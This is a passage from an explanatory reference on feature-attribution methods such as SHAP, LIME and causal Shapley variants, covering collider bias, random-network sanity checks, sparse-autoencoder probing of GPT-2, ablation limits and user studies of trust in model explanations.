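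Suppose the reading is 125. For a patient who ate nothing, the formula predicts about 85 without diabetes and 125 with it, so diabetes is almost certain. For a patient who ate 100 g of carbohydrate, it predicts 125 without diabetes and 165 with it, so the same reading makes diabetes very unlikely. The table shows how the exact probability depends on what the doctor knows.

| Known | Patient who ate nothing | Patient who ate 100 g |
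|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Only carbohydrate | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Only glucose | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Both | 0.998 | 0.00006 |

An ideal model would always return these probabilities. For the patient who ate nothing, adding carbohydrate before glucose does not change the probability, and adding it after glucose raises the probability from 0.073 to 0.998. The conditional SHAP score for carbohydrate is the average of these two changes, 0.46. For the patient who ate 100 g, the score is −0.04. On a chart of many patients, large breakfasts would get negative scores and small ones positive scores, as if carbohydrate protected people from diabetes.

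The model and the arithmetic are correct. Carbohydrate is a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the target by itself but improves prediction by removing noise from another feature. The doctor should take breakfast into account because it explains part of the glucose reading. At any fixed reading, the odds of diabetes fall by a factor of about five with each extra 10 g of carbohydrate.

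But eating more would not help the patient. If the patient who ate nothing had eaten 100 g before the test, the glucose reading would have been 165 instead of 125. Both inputs would change, and the model would still return 0.998. The output falls to 0.00006 only if someone changes the carbohydrate entry without changing the glucose entry.

Glucose is the collider in this example, since breakfast and diabetes both raise it. Its own score can't be read as a cause of diabetes either, because glucose is an effect of the disease. Skipping breakfast lowers the glucose reading but doesn't affect the diabetes.

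Collider bias can also give a real cause a score with the wrong sign. In a second simulation by Martin and Haufe, the patient has fasted and the features are glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index. A high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes in this simulation, as it does in reality, and on its own is positively associated with the disease. But its Shapley values are negative overall, because they mostly reflect comparisons between people with the same blood sugar.

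### Scoring one feature at a time

Collider bias comes from holding other features fixed, so one way to avoid it is to score each feature alone. The score is $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j]-\mathbb{E}[Y]$, the average outcome for people with a given value of the feature minus the average for everyone. For carbohydrate, this score is zero for every patient.

This loses a lot of information. Both patients with a reading of 125 would get −0.077 for glucose, although one almost certainly has diabetes and the other almost certainly doesn't. The score is negative because 125 is closer to the average for people without diabetes (109) than to the average for people with it (149).

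Some features matter only in combination. Suppose the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two coins lands heads. Neither coin says anything about the outcome by itself, so both score zero, yet together they determine it completely. (Martin and Haufe illustrate this with the product of two variables that are each 0 or 1, which doesn't quite work. If either variable is 1, the chance that the product is 1 rises from 1/4 to 1/2.)

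Single-feature scores also do nothing about confounding. Coffee on its own still predicts lung cancer.

### Adding causal knowledge to the scores

Several methods keep Shapley's averaging but use a causal diagram to determine what to average. These are their scores for the two patients with a reading of 125, calculated from the breakfast formula for the ideal model.

| Method | Ate nothing: carbohydrate | Ate nothing: glucose | Ate 100 g: carbohydrate | Ate 100 g: glucose |
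|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional SHAP | 0.46 | 0.39 | −0.04 | −0.11 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 0 | 0.85 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Causal Shapley | 0.39 | 0.46 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | −0.11 |

**Asymmetric Shapley values**, which Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed, need only a full or partial causal ordering of the features. They average only over the orders in which causes come before their effects, so a feature's score is what it adds to the prediction once its causes are known. Breakfast comes before glucose, so carbohydrate adds nothing and glucose gets all the credit. If the order were reversed by mistake, carbohydrate would get 0.92 for the patient who ate nothing, twice its conditional score.

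Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, found that asymmetric scores can change for no good reason. In the two-coin example, each coin scores 1/4 when the outcome is 1. Adding an arrow of strength zero from the first coin to the second leaves the data unchanged, but the asymmetric scores become 0 for the first coin and 1/2 for the second.

Martin and Haufe found another inconsistency. Suppose diabetes raises glucose and high glucose makes people thirsty. Glucose always comes before thirst, so thirst adds nothing and scores zero, even though thirst alone is evidence of diabetes. If the chain ran from thirst through glucose to diabetes, thirst would get a score for the evidence it provides by itself.

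**Causal Shapley values** are Heskes and colleagues' own proposal. They keep all the orders and change the value function to

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid \mathrm{do}(X_S=x_S)\bigr],$$

the model's average output after an intervention sets the features in $S$ to their values. Unlike Janzing and colleagues, who intervene on the entries in the program, Heskes and colleagues intervene on the real features, so changing the season also changes the temperature.

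Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and doesn't use the season. Season still gets some credit because it affects the temperature. If a model instead predicts hotel bookings from the season and doesn't use temperature, temperature gets no credit, because changing the temperature doesn't change the season. Conditional SHAP would give credit to the unused feature in both cases.

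The user has to supply a partial causal order and, for features with the same place in that order, say whether they correlate because of a hidden common cause or because they influence each other. The user can't detect a mistake in these assumptions from the data. Heskes and colleagues construct four causal structures for two features, all of which produce the same distribution of data, but the correct scores differ between them.

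Heskes and colleagues tried the method on bike rentals in Washington, D.C. It was about 13°C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, which is cool for October and mild for December, and their model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. Marginal SHAP explained the two predictions almost identically, mainly by temperature. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season, and causal values divided it between season and temperature. They consider the causal explanation the most sensible. They may well be right, but nobody knows the true effects of season and temperature on those rentals, so the test shows only that the methods differ. The researchers acknowledge that user studies are still needed.

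The larger limitation is that causal Shapley values explain the model's output, not the real outcome. In the subscription example, large discounts would have negative scores even with a perfect diagram, because the model's output falls as the discount rises. In the breakfast example, carbohydrate still looks protective. Martin and Haufe call that result false, though it accurately describes what the model does when the glucose entry stays at 125.

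**Causal SHAP**, from a 2025 paper of that name, learns the causal diagram from the data, so the user doesn't have to provide one. It uses the PC algorithm, which starts with links between all the variables and removes the link between any two that become independent once others are held fixed. A second algorithm estimates the strength of the causal effects. The method uses these estimates to adjust the SHAP scores, aiming to reflect each feature's estimated causal influence and not just its correlation with the target. In the paper's tests on simulated and real data, features that were only correlated with the target got lower scores.

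The PC algorithm often can't determine which way an arrow points, and it assumes that there are no hidden common causes. In the subscription data, need for the product is a hidden common cause. A learned diagram could therefore be wrong about discounts in the same way as the original model, while looking more trustworthy.

**do-Shapley** replaces the model's output with the real outcome and intervenes on every feature it considers. It gives zero to both carbohydrate and glucose, since neither causes diabetes in the formula. Martin and Haufe count this as a drawback because glucose is informative. But zero is the right answer for someone who wants to know what to change, and do-Shapley is the only method in the table that gives it for both features.

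**cc-Shapley** is Martin and Haufe's method, and the name is short for "causal context". It replaces the term in square brackets in Shapley's formula with

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,\mathrm{do}(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(S)].$$

The method observes the feature being scored and sets the others by intervention. If a doctor could set a patient's glucose level directly, the level would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing how much carbohydrate the patient ate at breakfast would not help predict the disease. Carbohydrate therefore scores zero. Martin and Haufe prove that any feature with no open path to the outcome in the causal diagram also scores zero.

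The scores no longer add up to the prediction minus the average. For the patient who ate nothing, they add up to 0.39, but the prediction is 0.85 above the average.

A cc-Shapley score also doesn't measure the effect of changing a feature, because the method only observes the feature it scores. Glucose, for example, gets a positive score because it is a symptom of diabetes. Confounding can also affect the score. Suppose a table contains both coffee and smoking, and only smoking causes cancer. Half of coffee's score comes from the term for coffee alone, which is positive for heavy coffee drinkers because they smoke more. Causal and asymmetric Shapley values would both give coffee zero if the model is accurate and the diagram is right. So cc-Shapley handles the breakfast example correctly but not the coffee example, and the reverse is true of causal Shapley values.

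Martin and Haufe tested their approach on 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each. They compared the weight of one feature by itself with its weight after adding a second feature. Where the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it often changed the weight a lot, while intervening on it hardly changed the weight. They learned the diagrams from the data with DirectLiNGAM, an algorithm designed for linear systems with non-Gaussian noise. This was a favourable case, because they had simulated systems of that kind.

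cc-Shapley was also tested on real measurements of eight proteins whose causal relations are known from earlier work. For two of the proteins, ordinary Shapley values differed from the single-feature scores, and the cc-Shapley values were closer to those scores. This is the expected result if colliders caused the difference, but there are no known correct scores to compare with.

cc-Shapley needs the full causal diagram and assumes that there are no hidden confounders. If an analyst draws arrows from carbohydrate and glucose to diabetes, as if all features were causes, the method returns the conditional scores, and breakfast looks protective again. It also takes a lot of computation, because it fits two models for each feature and each set of other features, which can mean 2,048 models for eight features. Martin and Haufe mention faster approximations but haven't tested them.

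### Causal claims in published research

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. It found that in 42.5 per cent of them, researchers treated the scores as evidence about the real outcome and not only about the model's predictions. The share was 16.1 per cent among the 56 papers from leading journals, so it was over half among the rest.

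Wang and colleagues count statements that a feature is strongly associated with an outcome, such as customers leaving, as well as statements that it causes the outcome. The share of papers with causal claims is therefore probably lower than the share they report. But some of the typical wordings they list are causal on any ordinary reading, such as saying that a positive SHAP value shows a "facilitative effect" on the outcome. They also cite a study that used SHAP to identify what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and then based advice to managers on the results.

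Wang and colleagues then tested such readings on 81 simulated datasets. The outcome depended only on the features in the table and noise, so hidden confounders were not a problem. On average, SHAP and LIME recovered the direction and relative importance of the features quite well. In the worst cases, however, the rank correlation between SHAP's ordering and the true one fell to about 0.5, and LIME got the direction right only about half the time. Among the properties of the data, correlation between features contributed most to these failures.

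They suggest training several equally accurate models and checking whether their SHAP rankings agree, which doesn't require knowing the truth. Across the simulated datasets, this agreement correlated at 0.79 with how well the ranking matched the truth, but only at 0.33 with how well SHAP captured the direction of effects. The check can't detect a confounder that every model lacks. For example, if hospital records leave out smoking, ten good models will probably all agree that coffee matters.

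Comparable figures for medicine are harder to find. Hettikankanamage, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), in *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed 44 journal articles from 2017 to 2023 that explained numerical predictions, eight of them in healthcare. SHAP appeared in 35 of the 44. They warn that SHAP's causal assumptions are a particular concern with varied biomedical data. Their count doesn't show how often researchers misread SHAP.

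Researchers may use causal language even after explicitly disclaiming causality. In *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest on 254 patients with bleeding deep in the brain. They state in their methods that SHAP "does not infer causality" and repeat the warning in their results. But in the results they also describe features of the brain scans as shifting from "protective to risk-promoting effects" above certain thresholds.

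The highest-ranked feature was the Glasgow Coma Scale score at admission, which measures consciousness, with higher scores being better. Luo and colleagues write that higher values "played a protective role". But the score largely reflects how much harm the bleeding has already done, so a high value predicts a better outcome without causing it.

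## How far a score reveals a mechanism

Even a score that correctly identifies a cause doesn't explain how that cause produces its effect, which is what philosophers of science call a mechanism. Someone who knew that smoking causes lung cancer would still have to find out what smoke does to lung cells.

Machamer, Darden and Craver's *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Entities are parts, and activities are what the parts do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists this among the three most cited definitions. Its defenders mostly offer it as a description of how scientists use the word, without strict necessary and sufficient conditions.

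In an old electric doorbell, for example, pressing the button closes a circuit, the current turns a coil into a magnet, and the magnet pulls a hammer onto the bell. An attribution method would give the button all the credit and the paint on the door none. Those scores are correct, but they leave out the coil and the hammer, the order in which they act, and what would happen if someone cut the wire to the coil.

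A model that predicts lung cancer raises the question of mechanism twice, once about the program and once about the lung.

### Programs with the same scores

Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* describes two ways to program a computer to multiply the whole numbers from 1 to 7. One program multiplies as it counts and keeps a running product. The other first counts down from 7 to 1, storing the multiplications, and then carries them out in reverse order. Halfway through, the first program holds a partial answer, while the second holds a list of multiplications still to do. Both return 5,040, and their results match for every other starting number too.

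LIME and SHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they must give identical scores to two programs that compute the same function. Integrated Gradients also uses the model's slopes, but those are the same for both programs too. The scores can still rule out some mechanisms. For example, a marginal SHAP score that is clearly different from zero rules out any mechanism that never reads the feature. But the scores can't distinguish between the mechanisms that remain.

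### Explanations of untrained networks

A method that reveals what a network has learned should give a different result for a network that has learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests based on this idea for saliency maps, which display each pixel's score as a brightness or colour.

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and redraws the map after each step. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of those labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so if its map looks the same as one from a network trained on the true labels, the map can't be showing anything about how images relate to their true labels.

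Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative slopes as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions without using a trained model.

The signs of the Integrated Gradients scores lost all relation to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the shape of the bird in one test photograph stayed visible for several more steps. The shape stayed visible because each score is a slope multiplied by the pixel's distance from the reference. If the reference is black, every black pixel scores zero whatever the slopes are, so a white digit on a black background will show up in the map even if the slopes are pure noise.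 Adebayo and colleagues didn't test SHAP, but for a linear model with a black reference, a SHAP score is also a weight multiplied by a pixel's brightness, so the digit would show up there too.

Passing these tests doesn't prove much, because a method that scored pixels at random would pass both. Failing them is also weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the first test depends on the images. When a picture contains only one object, a method that just traces outlines will always seem to highlight the right thing. In a modified version of the test, each picture contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted whichever object determined the label, and its maps looked different from those of a random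 network, so it passed, as did plain gradients.

The problem extends beyond saliency maps. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran what was then a standard analysis. Parts of the fish's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested each small region of the brain separately, and with that many tests, a few will come out positive by chance unless each one has to meet a stricter standard.

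*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, collects cases in which methods for explaining neural networks also return plausible results for random ones. In their own demonstration, they replaced all the weights of BERT, a language model, with random numbers and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output) still correlated with whether the review was positive. They deliberately left out a correction for multiple tests, which would remove those correlations, to show what happens without it.

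Their second result is harder to dismiss. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations, and it identified sentiment better than chance. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it. "Awful" still produces a different pattern from "superb", and the probe can learn the difference by itself.

Even an untrained network computes some function of its input, and a faithful attribution method should describe that function correctly. But the description shouldn't be treated as evidence of something the network learned.

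### Testing an explanation against alternatives

Méloux and colleagues propose to compare every finding with what the same method returns for networks that lack the mechanism in question. Suppose a probe on the trained network reaches some accuracy $T$. The researcher randomises the network's weights $B$ times, trains a new probe each time and counts how many of these probes do at least as well. The p-value is

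$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks that reach } T}{B+1}.$$

With 100 random networks, three of which match the trained one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get below 0.05 if none of them matches. (Méloux and colleagues write that no dead salmon can survive a test with fully random weights. Strictly, up to one untrained network in twenty would still pass at the 5 per cent level.)

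They tried this on three tasks. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer could be distinguished from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers could be distinguished from them. Much of the information about whether a word is a noun or a verb is already in the numbers that represent the word at the input, and random layers preserve it.

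The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations for their names. Here the random networks kept the trained word representations at the input, which alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while trained layers raised it slightly. By the end of the network, the difference between the two was clear. Some results can therefore pass this test, which separates the trained layers' contribution, modest here, from what the input representations already provided.

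To apply the same test to attribution, Méloux and colleagues suggest that $T$ could measure how well the scores correlate with the real effects of interventions. But gradients describe a linear model perfectly whether its weights are trained or random, so every random model would match the trained one and $p$ would be 1, even though all the scores were accurate. This result would show only that accurate scores are not evidence of learning.

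Random networks deal with one kind of error. Méloux and colleagues think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations often fit a network equally well, a situation that statisticians call non-identifiability. They therefore ask researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they are willing to consider, and how they measure mistakes. The quality of an explanation $e$ is then its average error over the chosen questions,

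$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\bigl[D(\text{the network's answer to }q,\ \text{the answer from }e)\bigr],$$

where $\mu$ says how much each question counts and $D$ measures the error.

LIME fits this scheme quite well. Its questions are the model's outputs for the altered copies, its permitted explanations are short linear functions, and its error is the squared difference between the function's outputs and the model's. If even the best linear function has a large error, linear functions are the wrong kind of explanation for that model. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all of them, along with how much the answer varies with the sample, the random seed and other choices.

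A researcher can still choose the questions that favour the explanation they already like. Méloux and colleagues concede this and ask only that researchers disclose the choice. They also exempt exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. Many uses of attribution are probably exploratory, though people don't always present them that way.

### SHAP scores for internal features

Scoring a network's internal parts instead of its inputs might get closer to the mechanism. Single activations are poor parts to score, because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers call the entries in this list features, and hope that each will stand for one recognisable thing. In this reference, "feature" means an input to a model, so we call these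 entries internal features.

If $x$ is the original list of activations and $z$ the longer one, the usual form, as in *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), a study of networks trained on neural recordings, is

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\bigr),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ so that the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$, while a penalty or a cap on the number of non-zero entries keeps $z$ sparse. These internal features also have a dead salmon problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automated measures of how interpretable the features are could not distinguish a trained language model from a random one.

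In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP identifies the internal features that matter. They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features at one of its layers. They trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. The probes were right about three quarters of the time. They then used SHAP and several other methods to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output.

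To find out what GPT-2's internal features do, Xie and Al-Moubayed intervened on them by ablation and steering. Ablation sets a feature to zero and runs the rest of the network as usual. Steering adds a fixed amount to the feature. After each intervention, they measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word had changed.

The main comparison used steering on 116 internal features. The table gives the rank correlation between scores and measured effects, first for the size of the effect and then for its direction. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

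| Probe | Scores | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural | Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural | Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Neural | Probe's own weights | −0.01 | not applicable |

Only four of the eleven associations survived. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the exercise with samples of 20 features, none did. The three attribution methods agreed with one another much more than with the interventions, and their correlations with one another on the neural probe ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because all three methods describe the same probe and use the same reference data.

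For the linear probe, the global SHAP scores probably failed on direction mainly because of how they were averaged, not because SHAP is unfaithful. Each score was the average of a feature's signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. With a linear model, that average equals the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's mean value in those sentences and its mean value in 100 reference sentences. Both samples came from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is mostly sampling noise and the sign of the score is nearly random. The probe's weights don't have this defect, and they did agree with the interventions on direction.

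Scores for single sentences keep their signs. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared these scores with ablation effects on 100 sentences, counting only the internal features that were active. The average correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural probe. These correlations are weak, but better than those for the averaged scores, which were clearly negative.

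SHAP also explained a different model from the one the interventions changed. The SHAP scores describe the probe, and are exact if the probe is linear, while the interventions measure effects in GPT-2. A probe can pick up information that GPT-2 carries but doesn't use when it chooses between "wonderful" and "awful". Xie and Al-Moubayed set up this mismatch deliberately because they wanted to know what matters in the language model. The low correlations therefore count against using a probe's scores to draw conclusions about the underlying network, but they don't show that SHAP misdescribed the probe.

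In another experiment, the researchers edited sentences so that the source of the change in sentiment was known. When they added a clause that expressed a feeling, SHAP scored a changed internal feature higher than an unchanged one 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When they deleted the one emotional word in a sentence, the figure was 52 per cent. They suggest that a deletion shifts many internal features slightly, none enough to stand out.

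These results all come from one small model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task. Xie and Al-Moubayed say it is an open question whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

### What disabling a part shows

Ablation is stronger evidence about a mechanism than a score is, because it changes the mechanism. Many internal arrangements produce the same outputs, so comparing outputs for different inputs can't distinguish them. If setting an internal feature to zero changes the output, the feature made a difference in that run. But a network with a part set to zero may be in a state that it never reaches normally. A sparse autoencoder also reconstructs activations imperfectly, which can itself alter the output. Xie and Al-Moubayed allowed for this reconstruction error by passing the activations through the autoencoder with no features changed and using the resulting output as the baseline for every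 effect.

An ablation that changes nothing is much harder to interpret. In a tiny example from Méloux and colleagues, a network has an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, that each copy $X$. The output is 1 if either part is 1.

| State of the network | Output when $X=0$ | Output when $X=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0 | 1 |
| $A$ disabled (set to 0) | 0 | 1 |
| $B$ disabled (set to 0) | 0 | 1 |
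| Both disabled | 0 | 0 |
| $A$ forced to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Disabling $A$ alone has no effect because $B$ still works, and vice versa. Someone who tested one part at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the output depends entirely on the two together. The same problem arose with inputs for the loan applicant who had both high income and high savings. In real language models, other parts sometimes compensate for a disabled one, which researchers call the hydra effect.

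A proposed circuit is a set of internal parts thought to produce the network's output. A common way to check one is to disable everything else and see whether the output stays the same. In this network, $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and the two together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between $A$ and $B$, because they are interchangeable.

Forcing $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0 makes the network return 1. If $B$ were the whole circuit, the network would return 0. Forcing $B$ to 1 similarly refutes the theory that $A$ is the whole circuit, so only the circuit with both parts is consistent with every result. A richer set of interventions can therefore remove the ambiguity, at least in a network this small. Méloux and colleagues knew which interventions to try because they had designed the network. In a large network, a backup pathway may operate only for certain inputs, and finding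 the interventions that expose it is an unsolved problem.

### From the model to nature

A complete account of a neural network's internal steps would explain how it predicts lung cancer, but not how the disease develops. Sullivan argues that we often don't need to know a model's internal workings to understand the phenomenon it predicts, and that the bigger obstacle is usually a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world, which she calls link uncertainty.

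Her main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, the coin moves to the nearest empty square. After enough moves the board is segregated, although the rule doesn't require any coin to have a majority of its own kind around it. It makes no difference whether the model is run with real coins or on a computer, or in which programming language.

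Schelling's board model shows how mild individual preferences could produce segregation without any institution enforcing it. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. It doesn't show that any real city became segregated that way. Evidence that real people's preferences play a part came only years after Schelling published the model, and Sullivan describes that evidence as limited. If researchers had instead found that institutional racism explained every case, the model would have run the same way but explained nothing about real cities.

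Sullivan extends this reasoning to neural networks. One of her cases, Deep Patient, predicts diseases such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes from medical records more accurately than its competitors. In her view, its opacity is not in itself what stops doctors from learning about schizophrenia.

The comparison with Schelling's model is rather generous to neural networks. Anyone can state his rule in a sentence, so researchers knew what to look for in real neighbourhoods. Nobody can state what Deep Patient does that simply, and nobody can collect evidence for a link without knowing what it is supposed to connect. Attribution could help, since a list of influential features suggests where to look, but this only provides a hypothesis that somebody still has to test.

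In a later paper, *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan argues that machine learning models in science work as highly idealised toy models, which can be useful without resembling their targets. Jensen (2026) discusses this analogy in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* and treats machine learning models as phenomenological models, which capture how a system behaves without describing what produces the behaviour. If that is the right category, we shouldn't expect to find nature's mechanism inside such a model, however closely we look.

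### A new class of antibiotics

Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, tested an explanation in the laboratory. They measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and how toxic the compounds were to human cells. They trained neural networks on the results, then used the networks to rate about 12 million more compounds.

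For the compounds with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, Wong and colleagues then looked for a rationale, a fragment of the molecule that the network would still rate as active by itself. This is closer to searching for a part of an image sufficient for the model's classification than to computing a SHAP or LIME score. Compounds that shared a rationale formed a candidate class. Of the 283 compounds they tested, the ones that worked against the bacterium came disproportionately from these classes. One class was effective against strains resistant to the standard drugs methicillin and vancomycin, and it reduced infections in mice.

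The explanation gave researchers a way to group molecules and a reason to test some before others, which was useful because no laboratory can test 12 million compounds. It supported a claim about the networks, that a certain fragment is enough for them to rate a molecule highly. The training data came from controlled tests on bacteria, which removes much of the confounding that affects hospital records. But a fragment might still get a high rating because it often occurs in the same molecules as the part that kills the bacteria.

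All the findings about bacteria came from experiments, which showed that the compounds kill them, that resistance doesn't develop easily, and that the compounds work in a living animal. Further experiments suggested that the compounds work by disrupting the difference in charge and acidity that bacteria maintain across their membranes and need to produce energy. No attribution method could have found this mechanism in the networks, because they had learned from molecular structures and growth test results, which contain no information about membranes.

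### Idealise, replace or estimate

Will Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends methods like LIME against the charge that they only rationalise. LIME's linear function works differently from the model it describes, but scientists often learn from false descriptions. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, yet it explains why a sealed container bursts when heated. Fleisher argues that a LIME explanation can likewise produce genuine understanding by leaving out what doesn't matter.

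This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses every simplification as false. How much it helps in practice depends on whether users know what an explanation leaves out. Engineers know roughly at which pressures and temperatures the gas law fails, but the corresponding limits of an attribution score are usually unknown. The linear fit to $2a+b+2ab$ omits the interaction between $a$ and $b$, and a user who sees only the two weights can't tell that anything is missing. The omission is harmless for deciding which input matters more, but serious for predicting what happens when both change.

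Cynthia Rudin draws the opposite conclusion in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation matching a model perfectly would be a copy of it, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. She recommends models that people can read directly, such as a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

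For tables of meaningful features, using a readable model instead of explaining an opaque one seems right more often than the popularity of SHAP would suggest. It removes the problem of the model's mechanism, because people can read the model's steps. It is harder to do for images and text, which have no short list of meaningful features to write rules about. It also doesn't reveal the mechanism in nature. A readable model trained on records without smoking would still contain a visible rule linking coffee to lung cancer, even though the link comes from smoking.

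Freiesleben and colleagues take a position between accepting the explanations at face value and giving up the black box. They accept that the individual parts of a network represent nothing in particular, but treat the whole network as an estimate of how features and outcomes are related. A researcher first writes the scientific question as a quantity defined without any model, such as the average mathematics grade of pupils with a given grade in Portuguese. Next, the researcher shows that the answer could be calculated from a perfect predictor, in this case by averaging its predictions over all pupils with that Portuguese grade. The researcher then uses the trained network in place of the perfect predictor and refits it on different samples to gauge the error.

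This comes close to what Méloux and colleagues ask for inside the model, with a stated target and uncertainty. It also shows which methods to avoid, since a score that corresponds to no quantity outside the model can't be used to answer a question about pupils. It gives a relationship between two grades, with a margin of error, but not the steps in between. Pupils who read well might do better in mathematics because they understand the wording of the questions, or because both grades depend on how much they study. To find out, somebody would have to give them the same problems in simpler language.

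## Whether scores help people judge a model

People can use attribution scores without drawing conclusions about causes or mechanisms. A doctor may only want to know whether to act on a prediction, and a hospital may only want to know whether to use a model. The scores may or may not improve these decisions, depending on who reads them, so researchers have to test them with people.

These tests need to measure whether an explanation helps people rely on a model when it is right and not when it is wrong. If the explanation makes people rely on the model more in both cases, it has increased their trust without making that trust better placed.

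The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust a model, or whether they would recommend it. Other experiments record what people do, such as how often they accept the model's answer. When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice,

$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|},$$

where $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the person's final estimate. Someone who values a flat at \$600,000, sees the model predict \$800,000 and settles on \$700,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A high weight is good if the model is right and bad if it is wrong, so an experiment has to include both kinds of prediction and report them separately.

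The accuracy of people's final decisions can also mislead. Suppose the question has two possible answers, the model is right in a share $p$ of cases, and people accept a share $a$ of its right answers and reject a share $r$ of its wrong ones. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)\,r.$$

If a model is right with probability $p=0.84$, and people accept its correct answers with probability $a=0.90$ and reject its wrong ones with probability $r=0.50$, then people are right 83.6 per cent of the time. If an explanation makes them five percentage points more likely to accept any answer, $a$ rises to 0.95, $r$ falls to 0.45 and their accuracy rises to 87 per cent, simply because they defer more to a model that is usually right.

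### LIME's experiments with people

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME with human participants, using a collection of messages from online discussion groups. They trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94.0 per cent of the held-back messages correctly. But it relied partly on quirks of the collection. The word "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion, appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. On a new set of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3 per cent, not much better than guessing.

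The researchers trained a second version after removing many of the misleading features by hand. It scored 88.6 per cent on the held-back messages and 69.0 per cent on the web pages, so anyone who chose by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier.

The participants were crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion. Each saw six messages, with up to six highlighted words per message for each classifier, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The experiment had four versions, with 100 workers each, that differed in how the words and messages were selected. In each version, most workers picked the better classifier, and they did best with LIME and a representative selection of messages.

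All 400 workers saw explanations, so the experiment can't show how many would have chosen correctly from the messages and predictions alone. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection and missed the problem. This suggests that the explanations helped, but the two studies involved different people doing different tasks.

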